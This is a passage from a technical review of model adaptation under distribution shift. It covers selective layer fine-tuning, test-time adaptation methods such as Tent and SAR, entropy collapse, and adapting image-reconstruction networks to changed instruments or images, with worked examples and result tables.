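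The most direct rule is to fine-tune the whole network briefly, see which layer changes most, and retrain that layer. In *Emoception*, Xia, Khan and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to a video transformer that predicts from game footage whether a player's arousal will rise, fall or stay the same. After the brief fine-tuning, they restarted from the original weights and retrained only the chosen layer and the classifier, about 8% of the parameters. They report no statistically significant drop in performance compared with full fine-tuning in any of nine games. But with only five pairs of results per game, the smallest p-value their test can produce is 0.0625, so it could not have found a significant drop at the 5% level, however large the drop was.

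### Diagnosing robot and driving models

Models that control robots have parts with distinct functions, which makes a diagnosis easier to interpret. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* studies five models with 93 million to 7 billion parameters. Each has regions such as an image encoder, a language model and an action head, which produces the robot's movements. The study first retrained each region r alone and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size:

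ρ(r) = ‖θᵣ* − θᵣ‖ / ‖θᵣ‖.

Changes in lighting and colour moved the image encoder most, and reworded instructions moved the language model most. New objects moved both the image encoder and the action head. The region that moved most under a given shift was the same in all five models and in two simulated environments. But a region can also move to compensate for errors elsewhere, as the third block did for the damaged last layer, so movement does not prove that a region was at fault.

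Measuring ρ requires training, so the study estimates it from ten unlabelled observations of the new scene. The estimate is, after rescaling its terms,

D(r) = w(r) · (1 − s(r)) · F(r) + (1 − w(r)) · G(r).

Here s is the similarity between the region's source and target activations, F is its average Fisher value on source data, and G is the size of its gradient under a loss that needs no labels. The weight w is close to 1 when the source and target activations have similar distributions and falls towards 0 as the distributions become less similar. For two of the models, the last term also includes a measure of the model's uncertainty. In a typical case, D and ρ ranked the regions in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The method then gives higher-scoring regions low-rank updates of higher rank and freezes those with very low scores.

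In simulation, with all the shifts combined, the largest model succeeded in 23.4% of trials without adaptation and 73.4% with the diagnosed updates. Uniform updates of the same total size reached 62.4%, and AdaLoRA, which adjusts ranks during training, reached 67.3%. Concentrating the whole update in the region with the highest ρ reached 56.1%. This is unsurprising when several things change at once, and it does not show how well updating one region would work under a single shift.

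The table shows successes out of 30 trials on a real robot arm after training on 20 examples of each shift. In the grasping shift, the robot had to pick up a teapot by its spout instead of its handle.

| Shift | No adaptation | Diagnosed updates | Uniform updates, similar size | AdaLoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 5 | 27 | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Spatial layout | 4 | 16 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
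| New object | 5 | 26 | 21 | 22 | 24 |
| Reworded instruction | 5 | 21 | 7 | 19 | 22 |
| Grasping | 0 | 13 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Mixed | 7 | 25 | 21 | 23 | 24 |

The instruction shift gives the strongest evidence for the diagnosis. The robot succeeded 21 times with 3.1 million trainable parameters, mostly in the later language layers, but only 7 times with about the same number spread over the whole model, a difference too large to attribute to chance. AdaLoRA came close to 21 successes, but with at least 45 million parameters. For the spatial shift, where objects partly hid the target, the diagnosis pointed to many layers and gave no advantage.

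The evidence from driving is weaker. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* adapts three models from Boston to Singapore and from Pittsburgh to Miami, without labels from the new city. It pairs similar scenes from the two cities and copies one layer's image or text activations from the old city into the computation for the new one. The layer's image or text score is how far this moves the predicted path on average. The method then trains layers with high image scores to produce similar activations in both cities, uses the old city's labels to train low-rank updates for layers with high text scores, and freezes the rest.

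The resulting path errors were 4.2 to 5.0 metres, only 0.015 to 0.13 metres below those from retraining a band of layers chosen by hand. In one of the six settings, the model without adaptation did slightly better. The paper's tables also differ from each other by more than these margins. For one model in Singapore, the extra error relative to Boston is 3.15 metres in the main results and 2.37 metres in the ablation study.

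The scores are less certain than the paper states. It calculates that 100 pairs of scenes give each score to within about 0.6 metres, with 95% confidence. With a maximum path difference of 20 metres, its formula gives 20 × √(ln 40 / 200) ≈ 2.7 metres, which is more than the range of the scores. The real uncertainty may be much smaller, because this is a worst-case bound and both pairs of cities gave nearly the same grouping of layers.

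### Testing every possible choice

A rule for choosing which layers to retrain can beat full fine-tuning or a few random choices without being good at selecting, because many other choices might have done as well. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, checked whether this was true of a rule that an earlier version of the paper had presented as successful. The rule computed each layer group's gradient on misclassified images and picked the three groups with the largest gradients. In a ResNet-18 that misclassified 453 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, retraining these three groups reduced the number of errors by 7.

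There are only 35 ways to choose three of the seven layer groups, so Pasichnyk tried them all with the same retraining procedure. The diagnosed choice ranked 11th. A random choice would rank at least that high with probability 11/35, or 0.31. The best choice removed 18 errors and the worst added 20, so all 35 accuracies lie within about 0.4 percentage points of each other. The three best choices all included a normalisation layer that the rule had ranked sixth of seven.

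The ranking did contain some information. Choices that included the group with the largest gradient removed 6.2 errors on average, while the others added 1.4. The diagnosed choice was about average among those that included the top group. The worst choices often included groups with small gradients, which suggests that the rule is better at identifying layers to leave alone than layers to retrain.

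With 35 choices, only first place in this test would have been significant at the 5% level. The exact ranks are also unreliable. Repeating the diagnosed choice changed its result by only one error, but another choice that had removed 22 errors in an earlier experiment removed 9 in this one. The test also involved no distribution shift, and the network was already 95.5% accurate on the kind of images it had been trained on, which left little for any choice of layers to improve. The result therefore does not contradict the experiments with damaged blocks, where the wrong choice left accuracy tens of points lower than the right one.

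A rule for choosing which layers to retrain should be tested against the other possible choices. Lee and colleagues did this for single blocks by retraining each one and reporting every result. The robot study compares its diagnosed allocation with random allocations of the same size. For the largest model, the diagnosed allocation scored 73.4%, while the random ones averaged 42.8%. But equal ranks across the same regions scored 61.9%, so random allocation is a weak baseline, and the average does not show how many random allocations would have matched the diagnosed one. The driving study has the same gap because it reports only one figure per model for random groupings of layers. Large models have too many possible choices to test them all, but reporting the full spread of results from many random allocations would show how unusual the diagnosed one is.

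## Adapting without labels

Comparing choices of layers requires labelled target examples, which are often unavailable once a model is deployed. For example, a camera in fog supplies plenty of images but no labels. Test-time adaptation updates a model during use from such unlabelled inputs, so it has to replace the loss ℓ with a stand-in that needs only the inputs and the model's predictions. A setting of w can then have a very low training objective and a very high error however much target data there is, a failure that labels would rule out.

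### Entropy as a stand-in for error

The usual stand-in is the entropy of the prediction,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and the sum runs over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, chose it because predictions with low entropy are more often correct and because stronger image corruption raises entropy. The link is loose, though. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the supervised loss was 0.22.

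A model trained to minimise the entropy of its predictions can drift towards giving every input the same answer with full confidence, which researchers call collapse. This constant answer has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, but with 1,000 equally common classes it is wrong 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues try to prevent collapse by training on whole batches with shared parameters, which makes the constant answer harder to reach but does not rule it out. The model can still give a constant answer when only its normalisation scales and shifts are trained, because setting all the scales to zero makes the output independent of the input.

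A two-class example shows how training can end up assigning every input to the same class. Let z be the log-odds of the first class and p its probability, and let the only trainable parameter be a number b added to every z. Gradient descent on the total entropy moves b in proportion to Σ zᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so each input pushes b towards the class the model already favours for it. With log-odds of 1, 1 and −1, the pushes are 0.20, 0.20 and −0.20. Their sum is positive, so b rises until the third prediction switches to the first class, which makes it wrong if it was originally correct. From then on, all three inputs push b upwards.

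Balanced predictions avoid collapse only if they are confident enough. With equal numbers of inputs at z and −z, the pushes on b cancel. A small disturbance to b then dies out if z = 2 but grows if z = 1. Severe shifts tend to make predictions less confident, which makes collapse more likely in this example.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

The simplest method needs no objective at all. A batch normalisation layer transforms each channel x into

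x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation. A finished network normally uses values of μ and σ from the source data. Re-estimation replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the current target batch and leaves every learned weight frozen.

Suppose a feature takes the values 3 and 7 equally often in the source data, so μ = 5, σ = 2 and the normalised values are −1 and 1. Brighter images add 4 to the feature, which gives 7 and 11. The source statistics normalise these to 1 and 3, but the next layer was trained on −1 and 1. The batch statistics, μ = 9 and σ = 2, restore those values. Re-estimating the statistics cancels any change from x to ax + b, with a > 0, if a and b are the same for every input.

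The batch mean can also move because some classes have become more common. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives medical screening and fraud detection as examples. Suppose a feature averages 0 for healthy patients and 10 for sick ones, and the next layer separates the two groups at a normalised value of zero. With equal proportions, the batch mean is 5, halfway between them. With 90% healthy patients, it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the dividing line moves from 5 to 1 although neither group has changed. If the feature is normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 2, the share of healthy patients misclassified rises from 0.6% with the source statistics to 31% with the re-estimated ones.

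### Tent

Tent re-estimates the statistics and also trains γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. For each batch, it takes one gradient step to reduce the average entropy of the predictions, and the update affects predictions starting with the next batch. Averaged over all severity levels of ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9% with re-estimation alone and 44.0% with Tent.

Which part was retrained mattered here too. When Wang and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the model never did better than it had without adaptation. Updating only the last layer helped at first and then did harm. The exception was a shift from computer-rendered objects to real photographs, where training every layer except the last lowered the error from 56.1% to 39.6%, compared with 45.6% for Tent.

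Tent also depends on a reasonably good starting model, as one would expect of a method that reinforces existing predictions. When a model trained on house numbers was adapted to handwritten digits, Tent cut its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, the error was already 71.3% before adaptation, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

### Freezing most layers to prevent collapse

Lee and colleagues tested whether freezing helps with MEMO, a method that adapts to one image at a time. MEMO makes randomly altered copies of the image, averages the model's predictions for them and minimises the entropy of that average. This pushes the predictions to be confident and to agree across copies. Lee and colleagues either reset the weights after each image or kept the updates. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

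| Retrained part | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, updates kept | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| First block | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Everything | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |

When the model was reset after each image, adapting all layers worked best on both datasets, since one image's update could not do lasting damage. When updates were kept, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to 1.8% with all layers adapted but reached 49.0% with only the first block adapted. Freezing the other layers lets the useful part of each update accumulate and, at least over this number of images, keeps the errors from dominating. Early layers were also the best choice for corrupted images when labels were available.

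The settings may partly explain the size of the collapse. For ImageNet-C, Lee and colleagues used 2,000 images per corruption and took the learning rate from the original MEMO paper, in which the model is reset after every image. Even with every other layer frozen, adapting the first layer lowered accuracy on foggy images from 55.2% to 46.5%. Lee and colleagues also tried freezing parts of Tent but did not get the results they expected, perhaps because Tent already freezes nearly all of the network.

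### Small batches, mixed shifts and sorted classes

The early tests of Tent used large batches with one kind of corruption and well-mixed classes. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, dropped each condition in turn. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Group and layer normalisation compute their statistics within each image, so other images in the batch cannot distort them.

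| Normalisation and method | One image per batch | 15 corruptions mixed | Images sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, unadapted | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Batch, Tent | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Group, unadapted | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Group, Tent | 21.5 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Group, SAR | 34.5 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| Layer, unadapted | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Layer, Tent | 47.7 | 16.5 | 47.3 |
| Layer, SAR | 56.3 | 57.1 | 58.0 |

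With batch normalisation, Tent failed in all three settings. A single image gives poor estimates, a mixture of corruptions has no single correct mean, and sorted classes are an extreme version of the 90:10 example. The other two kinds of normalisation remove this problem, but entropy minimisation can still collapse. Under severe noise, Niu and colleagues saw the network assign more and more images to one class, while the gradient suddenly grew and then fell almost to zero. With so small a gradient, further training barely changes the model, so it stays collapsed.

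Their remedy, SAR, has three parts:

- It skips inputs whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum, because many of these produce large, unreliable gradients.
- It minimises the highest entropy within a small distance of the current weights, which favours settings where a bad update changes little.
- It restores the source values when the running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously low.

For the layer-normalised network on inputs sorted by class, plain entropy minimisation averaged 47.6% accuracy. Skipping inputs raised this to 53.1%, adding the second part of SAR raised it to 54.5%, and adding the third raised it to 58.2%. The last gain came entirely from snow and frost, where the model would otherwise have collapsed. SAR still lowered accuracy in some cases, such as on elastically distorted images with group normalisation and sorted classes, where accuracy fell from 18.7% to 7.1%.

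*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked inside the network for the cause of collapse and found that the correlation between features fell or held steady while adaptation was helping, then rose sharply when the model collapsed. Penalising this correlation, along with any bias of the average features towards one class, gave accuracy 21.9 points higher than SAR in a long run on imbalanced classes, using a model with group normalisation.

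### Long streams and periodic resets

A method can look stable because the test is short. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually turns into another while the difficulty stays constant. On the easiest streams, the unadapted model's accuracy was 34.1% and Tent's was 3.9%. Re-estimating the normalization statistics for each batch reached 42.6% and did not collapse, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

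Press and colleagues then tried restoring the source weights every 1,000 batches. On the easiest streams this scored 49.3%, slightly ahead of the best earlier method, EATA (48.2%), which penalises movement away from the source weights. EATA was the only earlier training-based method to stay above the unadapted model at all three levels of difficulty. With a vision transformer, however, EATA scored 38.5% on the streams of medium difficulty, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for resetting.

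Resetting also discards useful updates. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and notes that one interval is unlikely to suit every stream. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets only when the entropy or the distribution of predictions drifts too far, which gained 2 to 3 points over fixed intervals on streams of medium difficulty.

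### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Under favourable conditions the older methods still work. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 at five severities, in batches of 200 images. Re-estimating the statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average and Tent raised it by 13.3, so most of the gain required no training. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mainly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. These losses were small; Tent lost 1.1 points at the lowest brightness setting, for example. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse over 256 batches, but Press and colleagues ran streams of more than 100,000.

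On ImageNet-C, training adds more to what re-estimation achieves, but it also takes time. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured how much of the gain remains under time limits. In the table's second column, images arrive as fast as the unadapted model can process them, and a skipped image counts as an error. In the third, the model has one extra second to adapt to each corruption and is then frozen. CMF, a 2024 method, had the highest average accuracy without a time limit.

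| Method | No time limit | Images at full speed | One second, then frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.7 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 16.6 | 0.8 |
| SAR | 44.1 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 11.5 | 0.5 |

Gradient steps made the trained methods 2.4 to 4.9 times slower, so at full speed Tent processed only 41% of the batches. The models in the last column failed because, once frozen, they relied on running averages of the statistics from about 20 batches or fewer, which had not yet settled, and not because of entropy collapse. A method that also minimises entropy but keeps the source statistics stayed at 32.2% after freezing. Re-estimating the statistics also lowered accuracy under defocus blur, from 17.9% to 15.1%.

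Progress in adapting models that combine images and text has been slower than individual papers suggest. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, compared 15 methods under equal conditions. On ten specialised image collections, a version of CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy without adaptation, 57.8% with an early method that trains a soft prompt by minimising entropy, and 59.4% with the best later method. On SigLIP, a similar model, only the early method improved accuracy, by 0.2 points. Higher accuracy often came with lower trustworthiness, which the benchmark measures partly by how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) finds that adapting normalisation layers works well on corrupted images but is less competitive on natural shifts, and that no approach is best for all shifts.

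### Deciding when to adapt

Because adaptation can do harm, several recent papers study how to decide whether to adapt. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, analyse a Gaussian model in which recentring the data helps only when the shift exceeds a threshold, which shrinks like 1/√n for a batch of n inputs. A short calculation gives the same scaling. If the true mean has moved by δ, doing nothing leaves a squared error of δ², while recentring on the mean of n inputs with standard deviation s leaves s²/n on average. Recentring is therefore better only if δ exceeds s/√n. For s = 2, that threshold is 1 with four inputs and 0.25 with 64.

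More inputs do not help if they provide the wrong kind of evidence. Jhawar and Wang show that no rule can choose reliably when two situations produce the same evidence but call for different actions. In the screening example, a batch mean of 1 could come from a 90:10 mix of unchanged patients, where re-estimation does harm, or from an equal mix in which a faulty instrument lowers every reading by 4, where re-estimation is correct. The mean is the same in both cases, but the standard deviation distinguishes them, because it is 3.6 in the first and 5.4 in the second.

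Wrongly deciding whether to update a model can lower its score by more than 20 percentage points. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) sorts cases by whether updating a wildlife classifier would help in the next period. In cases where updating would not help, always updating scored 65.3%, compared with 86.2% for leaving the model alone. In cases where it would help, updating scored 89.6%, compared with 64.6% for never updating. The study selected equal numbers of both cases, so these figures do not show how often each occurs.

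Evidence for existing decision rules mostly shows that they can save computation. The rule in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model only when its predictions for altered copies of an image disagree. It skipped nearly 85% of adaptations without reducing overall accuracy. However, a model can make the same wrong prediction for every copy, so agreement doesn't guarantee that skipping adaptation is right.

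The robot vision system in *When to Adapt* (Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) adapts without training during use. It has a library of low-rank updates, each trained beforehand on a labelled dataset, and combines those whose training images most resemble the current view. An earlier version of this approach chose updates again for every frame. The newer system decides when to choose again by combining three signals: a change in the scene's appearance, a poor match with the current updates, and new kinds of objects. This reduced the number of adaptations about a hundredfold while maintaining accuracy. The system can still choose unsuitable updates, but it has no entropy objective that could push it towards giving the same answer for every input.

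## When the signal itself is of a new kind

Labels do not help an adapted model if no setting of the retrained part can produce the correct outputs. This can happen under any shift, but it is a particular risk when the target signals come from a new class.

### Two frozen sine waves

Suppose every source signal has the form a sin t + b sin 2t. The frozen part computes the features sin t and sin 2t, and adaptation retrains only a and b. The signal 7 sin t − 2 sin 2t has the same form, even if no source signal had amplitudes like these. Two noiseless measurements at suitable times determine both coefficients exactly, and the model is then correct at every t.

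The signal 3 sin t + 4 sin 3t is outside the class. Over full periods, the product of any two of the waves sin t, sin 2t and sin 3t averages to zero, so the best fit is a = 3 and b = 0, which leaves all of 4 sin 3t unexplained. The mean square of the signal is 9/2 + 16/2 = 12.5, and the mean square of the unexplained part is 8. The error floor is therefore 8/12.5, or 64%, of the signal's energy, however many measurements the sample has.

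Retraining more coefficients doesn't help if they multiply the wrong features. Adding the frozen waves sin 4t, sin 5t, ..., sin 1000t would give the model 997 more coefficients and leave the error floor at 64%. Changing one number in the frozen part, the frequency of the second wave, from 2 to 3 would let a = 3 and b = 4 fit the target exactly. A small nonlinear adapter would also work. Since sin 3t = 3 sin t − 4 sin³ t, the target equals 15 sin t − 16 sin³ t, which needs only two coefficients, one for sin t and one for its cube.

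Training can still fail to find the solution with the new frequency. Fitting a and b first gives b = 0, so the frequency of the second wave has no effect on the output. The gradients with respect to that frequency and b are then both zero, and the parameters stop changing.

A narrow sample can also hide that the class is new. If all the measurements fall between t = 0 and t = 0.3, the old model with a = −17 and b = 16 matches the target to within 0.01. At t = π/2 it predicts −17, while the true value is −1.

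Deep networks have a similar limit. One way to reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements is to take a network that generates images from short codes, freeze its weights and search for the code whose image best matches the measurements. According to *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024), the main weakness of this method is that it cannot accurately reconstruct images outside the generator's range, which leaves a representation error. Later methods reduce this error by allowing small deviations from the range or by also adjusting the values in intermediate layers.

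### New wing shapes and new physics

Large differences in the data do not by themselves indicate a new class. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) assembles four kinds of industrial simulation, including hot rolling and heatsink design, and splits each into source and target domains by the range of one input parameter. In the hardest heatsink split, the outputs of the two domains were almost perfectly distinguishable, scoring 1.995 on a scale with a maximum of 2. The equations were the same throughout, so it makes sense to try adapting from target inputs alone, which the benchmark tests.

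Inputs alone are not enough to adapt a network when the physics changes, as in the airfoil study by Pochinapeddi and colleagues. The source data are 254,909 simulations of wings designed for turbulent flow. One target is a new family of wing shapes, and the other is the same family with the transition from smooth to turbulent flow also modelled. The network's only inputs are the wing's shape and the flow conditions, which have nearly the same distribution in both targets, so the network can learn which physics applies only from simulated flows.

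Without adaptation, the network's average error in lift was 88% of the mean lift on the first target and 94% on the second, hardly better than predicting no lift. Pochinapeddi and colleagues then retrained different parts of the network on 1,000 target simulations, chosen in one of two ways. A varied sample covered 851 wings, while a narrow sample covered far fewer wings, each under many flow conditions. The decoder is the half of the network that turns features back into a flow. The table gives the average errors in lift.

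| Retrained part (share of weights) | New shapes, varied sample | New shapes, narrow sample | Transition added, varied sample | Transition added, narrow sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation and output layer (0.05%) | 0.0478 | 0.0566 | 0.0602 | 0.0602 |
| Adapter (5% added) | 0.0353 | 0.0412 | 0.0464 | 0.0487 |
| Decoder (35%) | 0.0358 | 0.0399 | 0.0479 | 0.0493 |
| Everything (100%) | 0.0329 | 0.0387 | 0.0421 | 0.0478 |
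| Everything, from random weights | 0.0453 | 0.0537 | 0.0528 | 0.0605 |

Retraining the normalisation and output layers was worse than training a new network from scratch in three of the four settings and level with it in the fourth. Pochinapeddi and colleagues conclude that rescaling the old features is not enough. The comparison is closer than these results imply, though, because for the narrow samples the table gives the best of three from-scratch runs with different initial weights. The averages of those runs, 0.0598 and 0.0646, were slightly worse than the results of retraining the normalisation and output layers. Retraining these layers was still much worse than full fine-tuning.

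The adapter did much better. On the new shapes with the narrow sample, it recovered 83% of full fine-tuning's improvement over training from scratch, and in the other three columns it recovered 81%, 60% and 93%. With varied samples, the adapter's shortfall grew from 0.0024 to 0.0043 when the physics changed too, but with narrow samples it shrank from 0.0025 to 0.0009. Pochinapeddi and colleagues draw no trend from this, which seems right, because each figure comes from one draw of the data, and repeating full fine-tuning with other random seeds moved its error by up to 0.0034 on one target and 0.0042 on the other.

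The same adapter did far worse on a frozen network with random weights, including with the transition model added, where its error was 0.1150. Retraining only the normalisation and output layers of a random network gave errors of 0.5526 and 0.3497, about the same as predicting zero lift.

At 1,000 target simulations, the data savings mentioned earlier were 3.25 times for the new shapes and 2.58 times with the transition model added, but these figures depend on how one interpolates between the measured budgets. Other interpolation methods gave 2.8 to 4.8 times for the new shapes and 2.2 to 3.6 times with the transition model, though the saving was always larger for the new shapes. Their lead at 1,000 simulations is only just statistically significant (a difference of 0.68, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 1.25), and it reversed at 5,000.

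The composition of the sample also mattered. At 1,000 simulations, switching to the varied sample raised the saving from 3.3 to 4.0 times for the new shapes, but only from 2.6 to 2.7 times with the transition model. This may be because extra wing shapes fill a gap in the source data's coverage of shapes, whereas the source data contains nothing about transition whichever sample is used.

By the definition used here, adding transition creates a new class, because the source simulations have no transition term. A 5% adapter still clearly beat training from scratch. Much of the flow obeys the same equations as before, and the adapter is nonlinear, so it can do more than take weighted sums of the frozen features. A change of class means the floor may be above zero, but its height depends on how much of the new signal the old features can still help express.

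### A changed instrument

In image reconstruction, one can separate a change in the signal from a change in how the instrument records it. A scanner or camera produces measurements

y = Ax + noise,

where x is the image and the matrix A, called the measurement operator, describes the instrument. To save time, an MRI scanner may record only a sixth of the usual spatial frequencies, so y contains much less information than x. A reconstruction network fills in the rest using regularities in its training images.

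Suppose images have three pixels and are all multiples of (1, 2, 3). The source instrument records the first two pixels. The network estimates the multiple by least squares, as (y₁ + 2y₂)/5, and fills in all three pixels. If the images change to multiples of (1, 2, 5), the network still makes the third pixel three times the first. This error can't be detected from the measurements, because the instrument never records the third pixel. If the images stay the same but a new instrument records only the last two pixels, the ratios the network learned are still correct, and it only has to apply them to different measurements.

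In *Model Adaptation for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021) proposed three procedures for handling a changed operator without true target images. Let A₀ and A₁ be the old and new operators, and θ₀ the source weights.

**Parametrize and Perturb** retrains all the weights θ, usually for each new measurement separately, by minimising

‖y − A₁f(y; θ, A₁)‖² + μ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The first term is small if the new instrument would have produced the measurement y from the reconstructed image. Many wrong images also make this term small, so the second term keeps the weights close to their source values, much like the locality condition in CoDA.

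**Reuse and Regularize** retrains nothing. It starts from a rough estimate of x and repeats two steps, five times in the experiments:

1. Simulate the old instrument on the current estimate and apply the old network, which gives z = f₀(A₀x).
2. Combine z with the real measurements: x = (A₁ᵀA₁ + λI)⁻¹(A₁ᵀy + λz).

**Reuse and Regularize with fine-tuning** runs the same loop but also adjusts the network's weights to match the measurements.

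In the three-pixel example, suppose the true image is (1, 2, 3), the new instrument records the last two pixels, and λ = 1. The loop starts from (0, 2, 3), so the old network estimates the multiple as (0 + 4)/5 = 0.8. Combining its output with the measurements gives (0.8, 1.8, 2.7). The next two estimates are 0.88 and 0.93, and later ones approach the correct value of 1. But if the new instrument records only the third pixel, the loop starts from (0, 0, 3). The old network receives two zeros and returns zeros, so the first two pixels never change, even though the third pixel alone is enough to determine the image.

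Gilton and colleagues describe this limit using null spaces, the parts of an image that an operator does not record. Adaptation works less well the more the two operators' null spaces differ, and the reconstruction may then contain invented details.

They tested two networks: a U-Net, which maps the measurements to an image in one pass, and MoDL, which alternates between a learned denoiser and a step that matches the measurements. The table gives image quality in decibels for the case where the new operator is known. An increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is ten times lower.

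| Task and network | New operator, old weights | All weights perturbed | Loop, no retraining | Loop with fine-tuning | Trained for new operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deblurring, U-Net | 25.4 | 33.0 | 32.1 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| Deblurring, MoDL | 23.9 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.7 | 36.1 |
| Raising resolution, U-Net | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Raising resolution, MoDL | 22.3 | 24.6 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 32.0 |
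| MRI, U-Net | 27.5 | 29.1 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 32.3 |
| MRI, MoDL | 22.8 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 31.8 |

The loop without retraining beat perturbing every weight in four of the six cases. It can do this because only A changes, and A enters the calculation explicitly, so the network doesn't have to learn anything about the images. Fine-tuning within the loop gave the best adapted result in every case.

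Accuracy dropped when the new operator had to be estimated along with the image. For deblurring with the U-Net, which meant estimating the 49 entries of the blur pattern, the score of the loop without retraining fell from 32.1 to 27.7 decibels. Total variation, a classical method without learned components, scored 27.6.

A network that has not been adapted can perform worse when the instrument supplies more data. When Gilton and colleagues gave half of the MRI frequencies to the U-Net trained on a sixth of them, quality fell from 31.5 to 27.0 decibels. The loop raised it to 35.1, close to the 35.7 of a network trained at that sampling rate. With only a twelfth of the frequencies, the loop reached 27.3, compared with 29.5 for a network trained at that rate. A single U-Net trained on five sampling rates scored 0.9 to 1.8 decibels lower at each rate than a network trained for that rate alone,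 though applying the loop afterwards recovered some or all of the difference. Gilton and colleagues leave open how to adapt when the operator and the images change together.

### Changed images

When the images change, matching the measurements provides no information about the parts that the instrument does not record, but an extra assumption can provide some. In computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs a cross-section from X-ray views at many angles, a rotated body is as plausible as an upright one. *Equivariant imaging* uses this symmetry. It rotates a reconstruction, simulates a scan of the rotated image, reconstructs an image from that scan, and penalises any difference between the two images.

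Xu, Li and Tang (2025), in *Fast Equivariant Imaging*, developed a faster version that alternates between improving an estimate of the image and training the network towards it. They took a U-Net trained on body scans with 50 views and adapted it, without using true images, to brain scans, to scans from another dataset, and to body scans with only 25 views. The table gives image quality in decibels.

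| Retrained part and loss | Brain scans | Another dataset | Half the views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 24.9 | 27.0 |
| Small added layer, symmetry loss | 35.5 | 23.8 | 28.0 |
| Everything, measurements only | 35.1 | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| Everything, symmetry loss | 36.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Everything, fast version | 37.8 | 33.4 | 32.2 |

Under the same symmetry loss, retraining the whole network gained 8 decibels on the new dataset, while retraining only the small layer lost about 1 decibel. Switching to a new organ scanned in the same way hurt performance much less than switching to a new dataset. Part of that difference comes from the scans themselves, because a standard reconstruction formula with no learned parts also scored almost 10 decibels lower on the new dataset than on the brain scans.

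An error floor could explain why adapting the small layer did worse than adapting the whole network, but not why it did worse than no adaptation. The layer can pass its input through unchanged, so it could have matched the unadapted network. Its training must therefore have reduced the symmetry loss while making the image worse, or gone wrong in some other way. The layer may also have been at a disadvantage because it came from a much deeper kind of network and Xu and colleagues moved it into their U-Net for the comparison.

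The result was different under a milder shift, in which only the measurement noise changed. At the lowest noise level, retraining the small layer and retraining the whole network both reached 34.7 decibels, up from 30.3 without adaptation. At ten times that noise, retraining the small layer reached 29.1 decibels, and retraining the whole network reached 31.3.

Chen, Ding and Ye (2026), in *Transferable Optimization Network for Cross-Domain Image Reconstruction*, give each kind of image its own small part from the start. They reconstruct an MRI image x by minimising

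½‖PFx − y‖² + ‖h(g(x))‖₂,₁,

where F is the Fourier transform and P selects the recorded frequencies. The second term adds up the lengths of the feature vectors that the networks g and h compute from x, and training shapes these networks so that minimising the whole expression gives accurate images. The extractor g has 36,864 parameters and is the same for all images, while each kind of image has its own adapter h with about 9,200. A change of instrument only requires a new P in the formula, although Chen and colleagues also trained new adapters for new sampling rates.

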